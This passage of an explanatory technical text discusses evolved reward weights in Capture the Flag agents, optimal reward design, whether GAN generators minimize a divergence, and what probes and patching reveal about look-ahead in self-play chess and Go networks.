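selection: maximize the probability that the agent's team wins

Here ρₜ is the game event at step t, w is the weight that the agent's reward gives to that event, and γ, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. The agents acted 15 times a second, so a reward ten seconds away counted 22% as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away about 0.01% as much. The agents therefore learned mostly from rewards in the next several seconds, while selection depended on the whole match.

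The internal reward covered 13 kinds of event. The table shows how many points each earns under the default scoring of Quake III Arena, the video game the researchers adapted. In the last column, the tagged player is the agent itself.

| Event | By the agent | By its teammate | By opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing the flag | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Picking up the flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returning a dropped flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
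| Tagging a flag carrier | 2 | – | 0 |
| Tagging a player without the flag | 1 | – | 0 |

The evolved rewards started from random weights between 0.1 and 10 in size, positive for events in the first two columns and negative for those in the last. Periodically, the algorithm compared an agent with another from the population, using Elo ratings to estimate its chance of winning. If that chance fell below a threshold, the agent copied the stronger one's policy, reward weights and other settings. Each copied weight then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, and the agent played at least 1,000 games before the next change. These rules could never change a weight's sign, so training adjusted how much each event mattered but kept the designers' choice of which events were good or bad.

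Training lasted about 450,000 games. Early on, the agents' rewards gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. That weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for opponents capturing a flag doubled. Toward the end, the agents also defended their own base more, which Jaderberg and colleagues connect with the larger penalty. But the opponents were improving at the same time, so the penalty may not be the only reason.

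To see what the evolved rewards contributed, we can compare two populations with the same type of network, one that used Quake's default points and one that evolved its own reward weights. In a test without opponents, teams from the first captured an average of 14 flags per match and teams from the second captured 23. Adding a network that worked on two timescales raised this to 37. But Quake's scheme gives zero points for seven of the 13 events, whereas the evolved rewards started with a nonzero weight on all of them, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of evolving the weights from that of rewarding more events. A population with fixed random weights would have helped to separate the two.

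The full agents also played against 40 people with experience of first-person games, on maps new to both sides. Pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of people. People beat two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then only about 5% of the time. The agents reacted faster than people and hit 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people. But when the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to a similar level, the agents still won more often.

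Two professional game testers then looked for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. On a single complex map, they studied the agents' preferred routes and, after six hours, could win consistently by avoiding those routes. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time. The agents had trained on constantly changing maps, so there was little selection against predictable routes on any one map.

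### Why a limited learner may need a different reward

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated agents that each had two neural networks and tried to survive on a grid. According to the lecture notes *Chapter 3*, an evaluation network stayed fixed during an agent's life while an action network learned. Agents with enough stored energy reproduced, with mutations. Evolution could therefore change what counted as good in an agent's learning, without a programmer specifying it.

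*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) later gave a general account. It separates an agent's reward from its fitness, which is the designer's or evolution's measure of how well the agent's whole life went. The optimal reward for a particular learner and range of environments is the one that leads to the highest average fitness when the learner uses it.

In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and the best one was:

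| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row mattered most because the agent was hungry most of the time, and that row penalizes thirst by 0.04. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-only one had some penalty of this kind. But if the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agent didn't eat often enough.

Such a penalty helps because the agent has limited time to learn. With unlimited time, its learning algorithm would find the best policy for any reward, so a reward only for eating would eventually teach it to drink. A penalty for thirst teaches this sooner. In a second experiment, agents had to open boxes to get food, but no food appeared for the first half of their lives. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes in itself, so the agents already knew how to open them when the food appeared.

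*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, describes the general result as a reason for designers to give limited agents goals that differ from the designers' own. "Goals" here means reward functions, not what the trained agent pursues.

Making early games easier can also help a limited learner. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game in which each player tries to capture the other's base. They rewarded only wins and losses, but started with the bases two to six steps apart, close enough for a beginner to win by accident, and gradually moved them to at least 17 steps apart. The agent later beat the two strongest human players, 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. A designer who can make early games this easy may not need an internal reward, but then there are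 no evolved reward weights to examine.

### Evolving concern for others

The measure used for selection can matter as much as the freedom to evolve a reward. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, studied two games in which five agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so greedy picking destroys the crop. Each agent's reward was its own score plus the output of a small evolved network, which took the recent scores of all five agents as input.

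Without this network, agents scored about 0 as a group in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. Giving each agent its own reward network and selecting agents by their individual scores made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. An agent whose reward led it to clean would have helped its rivals as much as itself.

Two changes produced cooperation. One was to match cooperative agents with each other. The other was to give all five players in a game the same reward network and select reward networks by the group's total score, while still selecting policies by individual scores. The second change worked even when players were matched at random, and did as well as a reward that earlier researchers had designed by hand.

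The final networks differed between the games. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents in Cleanup only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding, whereas agents in Harvest also needed something to discourage overpicking. This interpretation is harder to establish than the meaning of a Capture the Flag weight, because an evolved network combines its inputs and many of its weights took arbitrary values.

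Newer systems automate more of the search but still need someone to choose the measure of success. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains a model to propose reward functions and scores them by how well policies trained on them perform in validation. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) searches for programs that cooperate in social dilemmas, and finds different kinds of cooperation depending on which measure of group welfare the search maximizes.

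### Rewards that fit one population

A reward that works well in one population may work badly in another. The clearest evidence is *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025), which simulates prey and predators that evolve together. Each animal inherits, with mutations, reward weights for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. It doesn't inherit its parent's policy, so it has to learn how to behave from scratch.

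The researchers ran the same simulation five times with different random seeds. Prey often evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which resembles fear, but in two runs most prey evolved a positive one, along with a strong reward for seeing other prey. In those runs, the predators' reward for seeing prey stayed near zero, perhaps because prey that approach predators are easy to find. Even within a single run, two different lineages of prey coexisted. One tended to stay in groups, while the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply.

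The Capture the Flag weights may depend on the population in a similar way. A large penalty for conceding a capture is useful against opponents who often capture the flag, but could make an agent too defensive against weak ones. The agents' success against people shows that their policies worked outside the population, but not that the same weights would be good for training new agents against different opponents. Researchers could test this by fixing the weights and training a new population.

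*PopuLoRA* (2026) trains a population of language models in which "teachers" write problems for "students". A teacher's reward depends on how often its current student fails, so the same problem can earn different rewards with different students.

### From the reward to the agent

For most agents, researchers have to guess which objective a policy might be pursuing. The Capture the Flag reward weights provide a precise candidate. If an agent's reward for a capture is four times its reward for a tag, for instance, we can predict when it should give up a chance at a capture to tag opponents instead.

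But the agent may not follow those weights. They changed during training, and an agent that copied a policy also acquired skills learned under earlier weights, so the final weights describe only the last stage of training. The network does have an output that predicts future internal reward, but it guides learning, and a separate output chooses the actions. A policy could keep choosing actions that used to earn reward without comparing their expected rewards.

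A method from Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, could provide a first check on whether an agent's reward describes its goal. They use language models to write reward functions, train a policy on each, and score every policy on every reward. They keep a reward only if the policy trained on it scores higher on it than all the other policies and random behavior. A reward can fail this test because, with limited training, a policy trained on another reward may do better. Their tasks involve single agents, but researchers could score the 30 Capture the Flag agents on one another's rewards in the same way. If several other agents outscored an agent on its own reward, that reward would be a poor description of its goal.

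Comparing how an agent plays when its team is ahead and when it is behind could help show whether it pursues its internal reward or victory. A capture has the same internal value in both cases, so an agent that maximizes its internal reward should play the same way against the same opponents. An agent that pursues victory should defend a narrow lead near the end and take more risks when it is losing. The agents could in principle keep track of the score, because each network has a memory and receives its latest reward as an input.

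If the score made no difference, the agent might be pursuing its internal reward or following habits. Researchers could then put agents with different reward weights in the same unfamiliar situation, such as one where they can either chase a flag carrier or pick up a flag. If their choices differed in line with those weights, even between agents with similar training histories, that would be evidence that the agents were pursuing their internal rewards rather than following habits.

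## Does a GAN generator minimize a divergence during training?

The Capture the Flag agents' rewards changed only occasionally during training. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the loss that trains the generator can change at every step, because it depends on another network that is still learning. The generator turns random numbers into a sample, such as an image. The other network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that each real or generated sample is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two kinds apart and the generator to raise the discriminator's estimates for generated samples.

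In an idealized version of the game, the generator minimizes a divergence between the distribution of its samples and that of the real data. Researchers often describe the generator this way, but ordinary training differs from the ideal in several ways.

### The ideal game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced GANs as a zero-sum game. Let p(x) be the probability of sample x in the real data, q(x) the probability that the generator produces it, and D(x) the discriminator's estimate that it is real. The discriminator's training maximizes the following quantity, and the generator's training minimizes it:

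V = Σ p(x) log D(x) + Σ q(x) log(1 − D(x))

For a fixed generator, we can find the best D(x) separately for each x. The derivative p/D − q/(1 − D) is zero when

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

So if a picture is three times as common among real samples as among generated ones, the best estimate is 75%.

To see what the generator minimizes against this discriminator, let m = (p + q)/2 be the even mixture of the two distributions. Then D* = p/2m and 1 − D* = q/2m, and substituting these gives

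V = Σ p log(p/m) + Σ q log(q/m) − 2 log 2 = 2 · JSD(p, q) − log 4

The two sums are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences of p and q from m. Their average is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when p and q match and reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.69, when they have no samples in common. If real pictures are half cats and half dogs but 90% of the generated ones are cats, the JSD is about 0.10. The generator therefore does best when it copies the data's distribution exactly, in which case the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere.

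Goodfellow and colleagues also prove that q converges to p if the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update, and each update is small and improves V. The proof adjusts the probabilities q(x) directly, not through a network's weights as real training does. Munk, Harvey and Wood call the condition on the discriminator the optimal adversary assumption in *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020), and write that it is "essentially never true in practice".

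### How practice differs

Training the discriminator to its optimum before every generator update would take too much computation and, with a limited dataset, cause overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore updated the discriminator once for each generator update in their experiments.

Even a perfect discriminator might not be useful. Sinn and Rawat (2017) point out in *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* that training uses finite sets of real and generated images, which almost never have an image in common. The best discriminator for those sets outputs 1 on every real image and 0 on every generated one, and its outputs anywhere else don't affect its score. It may be completely flat around each generated image, in which case it gives the generator no direction in which to improve. Sinn and Rawat suggest that real training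 may avoid this problem because the networks have limited capacity and the discriminator doesn't reach the optimum that the convergence proof assumes.

Most GANs also train the generator to minimize the non-saturating loss, −log D, instead of the original loss, log(1 − D). Early in training, the discriminator easily recognizes generated images, so D is close to 0 on them and the original loss is nearly flat. Its slope with respect to the discriminator's log-odds that an image is real has size D, which is 0.01 when D = 0.01. The slope of −log D has size 1 − D, or 0.99 in the same case, so Goodfellow and colleagues recommended it. The generator still lowers its loss by raising D, but the game is no longer zero-sum and the derivation of the JSD no longer applies.

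### One real point and one generated point

A simple example shows that a generator's training signal can differ from the gradient of the divergence. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) considers a case where every real sample is the number 0 and the generator always outputs the same number θ. Unless θ is exactly 0, the two distributions do not overlap, so their Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2. Because the divergence is the same for θ = 5 as for θ = 0.001, gradient descent on it would never move the generator.

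Now let the discriminator give each number x log-odds of ψx of being real, where ψ is the only parameter it can learn. If both players follow their gradients in V in very small steps, they move according to

dθ/dt = D(θ) · ψ, dψ/dt = −D(θ) · θ

Suppose θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0. The discriminator's slope ψ becomes negative, because smaller numbers are more likely to be real. This slope gives the generator a gradient for reducing θ, which the JSD doesn't provide.

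But the generator overshoots 0, because the discriminator's slope is steepest just as θ gets there. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope. The sum θ² + ψ² never changes, so the path is a circle, like the one in the game xy. The table shows the first half of the loop.

| Generator θ | Discriminator ψ | Distance from the data | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
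| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |

The JSD is at its minimum at the only equilibrium, θ = ψ = 0, but it doesn't distinguish the half of this path that approaches the data from the half that leaves it. The distance |θ| falls on the first half and rises on the second, so training doesn't steadily reduce that either.

Mescheder and colleagues show that a penalty on the discriminator's slope fixes the problem near the equilibrium. Subtracting (γ/2)ψ² from the discriminator's objective adds −γψ to its rate of change, and θ and ψ then converge to 0 for any positive γ if they start close enough. When γ is at least 1, they no longer circle the equilibrium as they approach it. With the penalty, θ² + ψ² falls at a rate of 2γψ², so training never increases it in this example. But it depends on the discriminator as much as on the generator, so it isn't a divergence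 between generated and real data.

### Experiments on the divergence account

Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, tested a higher-dimensional version of the same problem. Their real data lay along a line, and the generator started on a parallel line. The lines never meet, so the JSD again gives no useful gradient. A GAN with the non-saturating loss still moved its samples onto the data's line. This one success refutes the claim that such a GAN can't learn this task, though the fit got worse in higher dimensions when the learning rate stayed the same.

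They also varied the number of discriminator updates per generator update. The non-saturating GAN fitted the data worse with 100 than with 1, 5 or 10, so bringing the discriminator closer to its optimum didn't help. A penalty that other researchers had designed for a different divergence, the Wasserstein distance, made the non-saturating GAN more reliable too, so the penalty's benefit doesn't depend on minimizing that distance.

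Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *GANs beyond divergence minimization*, argues that the usual generator losses aren't divergences. A divergence reaches its minimum when the distributions match, at which point an optimal discriminator outputs ½. The usual losses keep falling as the discriminator's output on generated samples rises past ½ toward 1. A generator update can therefore push that output too high, and until the discriminator is trained further, its objective has a value that no divergence could produce.

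Jolicoeur-Martineau then trained image generators with many alternative losses, some of which are true divergences if the discriminator is optimal, and scored them by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of real and generated images (lower is better). With the standard discriminator, 29 of 30 alternatives scored between 56 and 67, and one failed completely. The non-saturating loss scored 58, and the original loss, which the JSD derivation describes, scored 90. True divergences did no better than the rest, and some did badly on a simple two-dimensional dataset. Each image model had only one short training run, so the small differences mean little, but the results don't suggest that a generator needs a divergence as its loss.

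### Games with no equilibrium

The JSD can at least describe where training should end if the generator can reproduce the data exactly. Real generators usually can't, partly because designers restrict their weights to keep training stable. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) prove in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that the game may have no Nash equilibrium in that case.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the real data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, while the generator can produce a bell curve with any mean but a standard deviation of at most 1. The generator that minimizes the JSD has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its samples cluster too tightly around 0, so the best discriminator's estimate D of the probability that a sample is real rises from 0.33 at x = 0 to 0.94 at x = 3. If this discriminator stayed fixed, the generator could lower its loss by moving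 its mean far from 0, where it would match the data much worse. The generator that minimizes the JSD is therefore not a best response to its own best discriminator, and no other generator and discriminator pair is an equilibrium either.

Some GANs have an equilibrium even though the generator can't match the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar give cases of this, including one in which the game uses a Wasserstein distance and the data are less spread out than anything the generator can produce.

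They also tested whether real GANs finish training at an equilibrium. They trained three types of GAN on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces, with 200,000 generator updates each. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 updates. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its loss. In all six cases the loss fell quickly, while the pictures lost their quality completely. Lowering the loss had led to good pictures only while the discriminator was also being trained.

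Farnia and Ozdaglar trace the difficulty to the order of play. Minimizing a divergence means choosing the generator that does best against the discriminator's best response, whereas the test for a Nash equilibrium holds the discriminator fixed. They propose a compromise, the proximal equilibrium, in which the discriminator may respond but is penalized for moving far from its current position. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains that, depending on the penalty, the result ranges from a Nash equilibrium to the solution in which the generator moves first.

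### The case for a divergence

Training uses only the gradient of the generator's loss, so Jolicoeur-Martineau's point that the loss isn't a divergence doesn't settle the question. Munk and colleagues prove that if the discriminator is optimal and the functions involved are smooth enough, the generator's gradient with the discriminator held fixed equals the gradient of the divergence. A generator trained against a nearly optimal discriminator might therefore closely follow the divergence's gradient, even if its loss doesn't equal the divergence.

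In *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020) extend this argument to the non-saturating loss. They show that when the discriminator is optimal, this loss has the same gradient as a different divergence, which they call the softened reverse KL. Up to a constant factor, it is the KL divergence of the mixture m from the data p. It heavily penalizes samples that are unlikely in the data but only lightly penalizes the generator for missing parts of the data, which fits the common observation that GANs make sharp but repetitive images. In a small test, they fitted a single bell curve to data drawn from a mixture of two bell curves. The original loss brought the generator close to the minimum of the JSD, and the non-saturating loss brought it close to the minimum of the softened reverse KL.

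This answers part of Fedus and colleagues' case. They had also noted that the non-saturating loss has a strong gradient for two widely separated bell curves, where the JSD's gradient almost vanishes. Shannon and colleagues reply that the strong gradient belongs to the softened reverse KL, so it isn't evidence against divergence minimization in general. Their reply doesn't cover the parallel lines example, because their analysis assumes that both distributions give every possible sample some probability. In the two-point example, the softened reverse KL is infinite for every θ except 0, so it is no more useful for training than the JSD. Shannon and colleagues recommend adding noise throughout the generator to avoid such cases, and acknowledge that real discriminators are never quite optimal.

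The Wasserstein distance can give the generator a useful gradient even when the two distributions don't overlap. It measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the two-point example it is |θ|, which shrinks as the generator's point moves toward the data. Wasserstein GANs approximate this distance by limiting how steep the discriminator can be. But the best discriminator's slope jumps from −1 to 1 as θ passes from positive to negative, and a discriminator that gets a fixed number of updates per generator update can't adjust that quickly. Mescheder and colleagues prove that with a fixed learning rate, a Wasserstein GAN trained this way generally fails to converge in this example, although it would converge if the discriminator were trained to its optimum before each generator update.

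Other researchers drop the assumption of a perfect discriminator and study what guides the generator when it faces a particular kind of network. In *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021) note that each generator update ignores how the discriminator would respond to it. Training can therefore have a useful gradient even where the JSD is constant, but it is then reducing some other quantity. They identify that quantity for discriminators in the limit of infinite width, where the mathematics is much simpler. In that limit, the generated distribution follows the gradient of a definite loss, which never increases during training. For Wasserstein-type GANs, this loss is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that compares samples in a way determined by the discriminator's architecture. This is good evidence that training can have a steady objective,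 but the objective differs from the one in the original derivation and depends on the discriminator's design.

*MonoFlow* (2023) offers a possible reason why so many losses work about equally well. If the discriminator supplies the exact ratio p/q, and each generated sample moves in the direction in which h(log(p/q)) increases fastest, where h is any increasing function, then the KL divergence of q from p always falls. Different losses correspond to different choices of h, which changes how fast samples move but not their direction. *Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models* (2026) similarly describes how a discriminator, held fixed while the generator updates, directs samples toward regions that the generator covers too thinly. A real generator can't move each sample independently, though, because all its samples come from the same weights.

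### R3GAN

The best modern results combine a changed loss with penalties on the discriminator. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an image generator called R3GAN. Its loss builds on *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018), which proposed having the discriminator compare how realistic a real sample and a generated one look, instead of scoring each alone. With the ordinary loss, a generator can do well by moving all its samples just past a single boundary between real and fake, even if it ignores whole categories of data. Comparing pairs of samples removes this shortcut.

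Huang and colleagues prove that the paired loss doesn't always converge alone, but does with a penalty on the discriminator's slope at either real or generated samples. The convergence proof covers only training that starts close to an equilibrium, with small learning rates and a generator that can match the data. These limits matter in practice, because in their experiment on a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, training with a penalty at real samples alone broke down early, even though the theorem covers that penalty. With penalties at both real and generated samples, training with the paired loss produced all 1,000 kinds, and training with the ordinary loss produced 693.

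With a more modern network design, this loss gave an FID of 2.75 on a standard face dataset, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a leading earlier model of similar size. R3GAN is strong evidence that GAN training can be stable without many special tricks. But the convergence proof analyzes how the two networks move together near an equilibrium, and doesn't show that any divergence falls during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise distinguishes the JSD theorem, which concerns an ideal objective, from any guarantee that alternating training is stable or that the discriminator's gradients are useful.

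### From generators to agents

An objective can correctly describe the equilibrium of training without describing any of the steps that lead there. Similarly, an agent trained by self-play may end up close to a Nash equilibrium even if each update only improved its results against the opponents it faced at the time.

The comparison with agents applies only to training, because a finished generator doesn't behave as an agent does. It turns random numbers into one sample, without observing the result, taking a second action or facing an opponent it could adapt to. Researchers can measure whether its samples match the data or would fool its last discriminator, but they can't block its usual way of achieving either result and see whether it finds another, as they could with a game-playing agent. "Match the data" may describe the generator's output very well, but it has no behavior over time that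 could show it pursuing that goal.

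## What have self-play networks been found to compute?

Researchers can examine what the network in a chess or Go program calculates before each move. Most of this work studies programs built like AlphaZero, which combine a trained network with a search that programmers wrote. If such a program plays to win, that goal could come from the network or the search.

### The parts of an AlphaZero-type program

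AlphaZero has one network with two outputs (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). For any position, the policy output p gives each legal move a probability, and the value output v predicts the game's result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

To choose a move, the program runs a tree search made up of many simulations. At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives KataGo's version of the score for a move c:

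V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average predicted result of the positions explored after move c, P(c) is the policy's probability for c, N(c) is the number of earlier simulations that went through c, and N is the total for all moves. Suppose 79 of 100 simulations went through move A, which has V = 0.10 and P = 0.6, and the other 21 went through move B, which has V = 0.05 and P = 0.4. A scores 0.18 and B scores 0.25, so the next simulation goes through B. After the last simulation, the program usually plays the move with the most simulations.

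Training then reduces the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights, where π(a) is the share of simulations that went to move a. The value output learns to predict the results of self-play games, and the policy output learns to imitate the search. Nothing in this formula rewards the policy directly for winning. Winning matters because the programmers scored finished games by who won and wrote a search that favors moves with good predicted results.

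The value output is also specific to one opponent, the program itself, because the program played both sides of every training game. In the earlier notation, it estimates J(π, π) from the current position, not J(π, μ) for the actual opponent μ. If a trap would beat most club players but not the program, the program would rate it as a poor move even against a club player.

### Winning by half a point

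AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, played the world's top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, in 2017 and won the first game of the match by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Go programs of this type often give up points late in the game when they are far ahead.

The habit makes sense if the program maximizes its chance of winning. Suppose one move leads to a 20-point win 95% of the time and a 5-point loss otherwise, while another leads to a 1-point win 99% of the time and a 1-point loss otherwise. The first has a higher average margin, 18.75 points against 0.98, but a program that maximizes its chance of winning should choose the second. If two moves are both certain to win, they are equally good by this measure, so the program may give up points without making the win any safer. Assuming that the program maximizes its chance of winning therefore predicts these games better than assuming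 that it maximizes its margin.

Wu wanted KataGo to be more useful for analyzing human games and for playing with handicaps, so KataGo's search also values points. To +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, it adds

0.4 · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

where x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network expects when the search begins, b is the width of the board, and π is the ordinary mathematical constant. (The weight was 0.5 for the first two days of training.) The extra term always lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so even the narrowest win is worth more than any loss. But on a full-sized board, a KataGo that expects to win by 20 points would gain about 0.013 from one more point. It would accept up to about a 0.6% risk of losing by one point to get it.

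*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) describes a program that estimates its chance of winning at many values of komi, the bonus points a player receives for moving second. The program can therefore aim for a larger margin by choosing moves that would still win if it had to give the opponent extra points.

Changing the score weight in KataGo's search from 0.4 to zero would remove the search's explicit reward for points. The network would stay the same, and its policy output would still reflect the searches it had learned to imitate. To find out whether the network has an aim of its own, researchers have to study it without the search.

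### Human concepts inside the network

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues used linear probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal values, fitted to predict some property of the position. Lin, Jin and colleagues report in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) that this work found concepts that match human chess knowledge and can be detected with these simple probes.

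A probe can show that a network contains some information, but Cruz (2025) points out in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network may not use it to choose its move. Finding concepts in a network also doesn't show that the network plans, because concepts would be useful to one that relies on rules of thumb too.

Lin and colleagues broke down the computation of a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. They found a feature that is active mainly when the network predicts a very good result. About 90% of the squares where it was active belonged to positions with a predicted value above 0.8, though it was inactive in more than half of such cases. This is close to an internal signal for "winning". But Leela's policy and value outputs share most of the network, so the signal might help predict results without influencing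 which move the network prefers.

### Look-ahead in Leela

To show that a network looks ahead, researchers need evidence that its calculations about future moves affect the move it chooses. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) provides such evidence for the chess network Leela. The study used Leela's policy output without search, so each choice came from a single pass through the network's 15 layers. Each layer has a separate set of internal values, called activations, for each of the 64 squares.

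The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network did not, each with a single winning line. The player makes the first and third moves in the line, and the opponent makes the second. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position, for example by removing a piece, that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then used a method called activation patching, in which they ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered position. If this replacement makes the correct first move much less likely, Leela was relying on information stored at that square.

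In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, averaged 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

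Together, the experiments are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in these puzzles. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary games, because the researchers deliberately chose positions that were hard to solve with simple patterns.

Cruz extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe could detect the seventh move only weakly. In 609 puzzles with two good lines, Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, which suggests that it weighs alternatives. However, patching the opponent's moves had no significant direct effect, though probes could partly decode them. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

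### Winning moves that the network doesn't play

Even when Leela computes a winning line, it may choose another move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, connected each layer's activations directly to the policy output to see which move Leela would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favored the correct move but the final output didn't. Jenner and colleagues' tests still detected look-ahead in these puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller.

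In 87% of these puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice. Leela usually preferred a quiet move, and the researchers found that its later layers increasingly favor king safety and reducing the opponent's threats. When they adjusted one late layer to put less weight on those threats, Leela solved 72% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

Leela's value output predicted a better result after the correct move than after the move the policy chose in 97% of these puzzles. The policy therefore doesn't reliably choose the move that the same network rates as most likely to win. This comparison slightly favors the value output, because it required running the network again on the position after each move, which amounts to a one-move search.

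Training Leela to imitate a search doesn't explain these errors. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, it gave the correct move 93% of its simulations on average. They attribute the errors to habits that are sensible in ordinary play, and their tournament results support this. Leela's rating was 1,670 when they stopped it one layer early and 2,268 with the final layer, even though that layer accounts for most of the lost solutions.

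Lin and colleagues describe a position in which the newer Leela network, playing White, could checkmate in one move. The network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. Removing a white pawn that had nothing to do with the checkmate raised the move's probability to 91.7%. They traced the error to the network giving too much weight to defense. As with KataGo's misjudgment of rings of stones, the network seems to have applied a useful rule of thumb in the wrong position.

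In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained a Leela network further through self-play without search, rewarding it for wins and draws instead of imitation. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength was level or slightly higher. The training penalized the network for dropping moves it had originally favored, so this small change is weak evidence of what longer or less constrained training might achieve.

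A copy trained on puzzles alone made the largest gains in solving tactical puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points in play. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor measure of how well a policy serves the goal of winning games.

### Does strong chess require a learned search?

In 2019 Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that games such as chess and Go can't be played well with fixed rules of thumb alone. Unless programmers build in a search, the network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search itself.

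Their reasoning is that training has to spread its effort over every kind of situation, whereas a learned search can concentrate on the current one. Let P be the total effort available in training, N the number of different situations, x the effort that a learned search can apply to each situation as it arises, and f(x) the training effort needed to produce that search. The total effort applied to each situation is then

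(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, and training uses 500 of it to produce a search that adds 10 units in each situation. With 10 situations, the search lowers the total per situation from 100 to 60, because the effort would have been better spent on rules for each one. With 1,000 situations, it raises the total per situation from 1 to 10.5. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that each situation needs a completely different policy, so it leaves out rules of thumb that work in many positions.

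Networks can now play strong chess without built-in search, although their measured ratings vary. Jenner and colleagues report a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess for the Leela network they studied. Sandmann and colleagues measured 2,099 to 2,306 there for the same network, with some randomness in its opening moves. Ratings also depend on the pool of opponents. Miłosz and colleagues note that another program without a tree search was rated 2,895 against people online but 2,299 against other programs.

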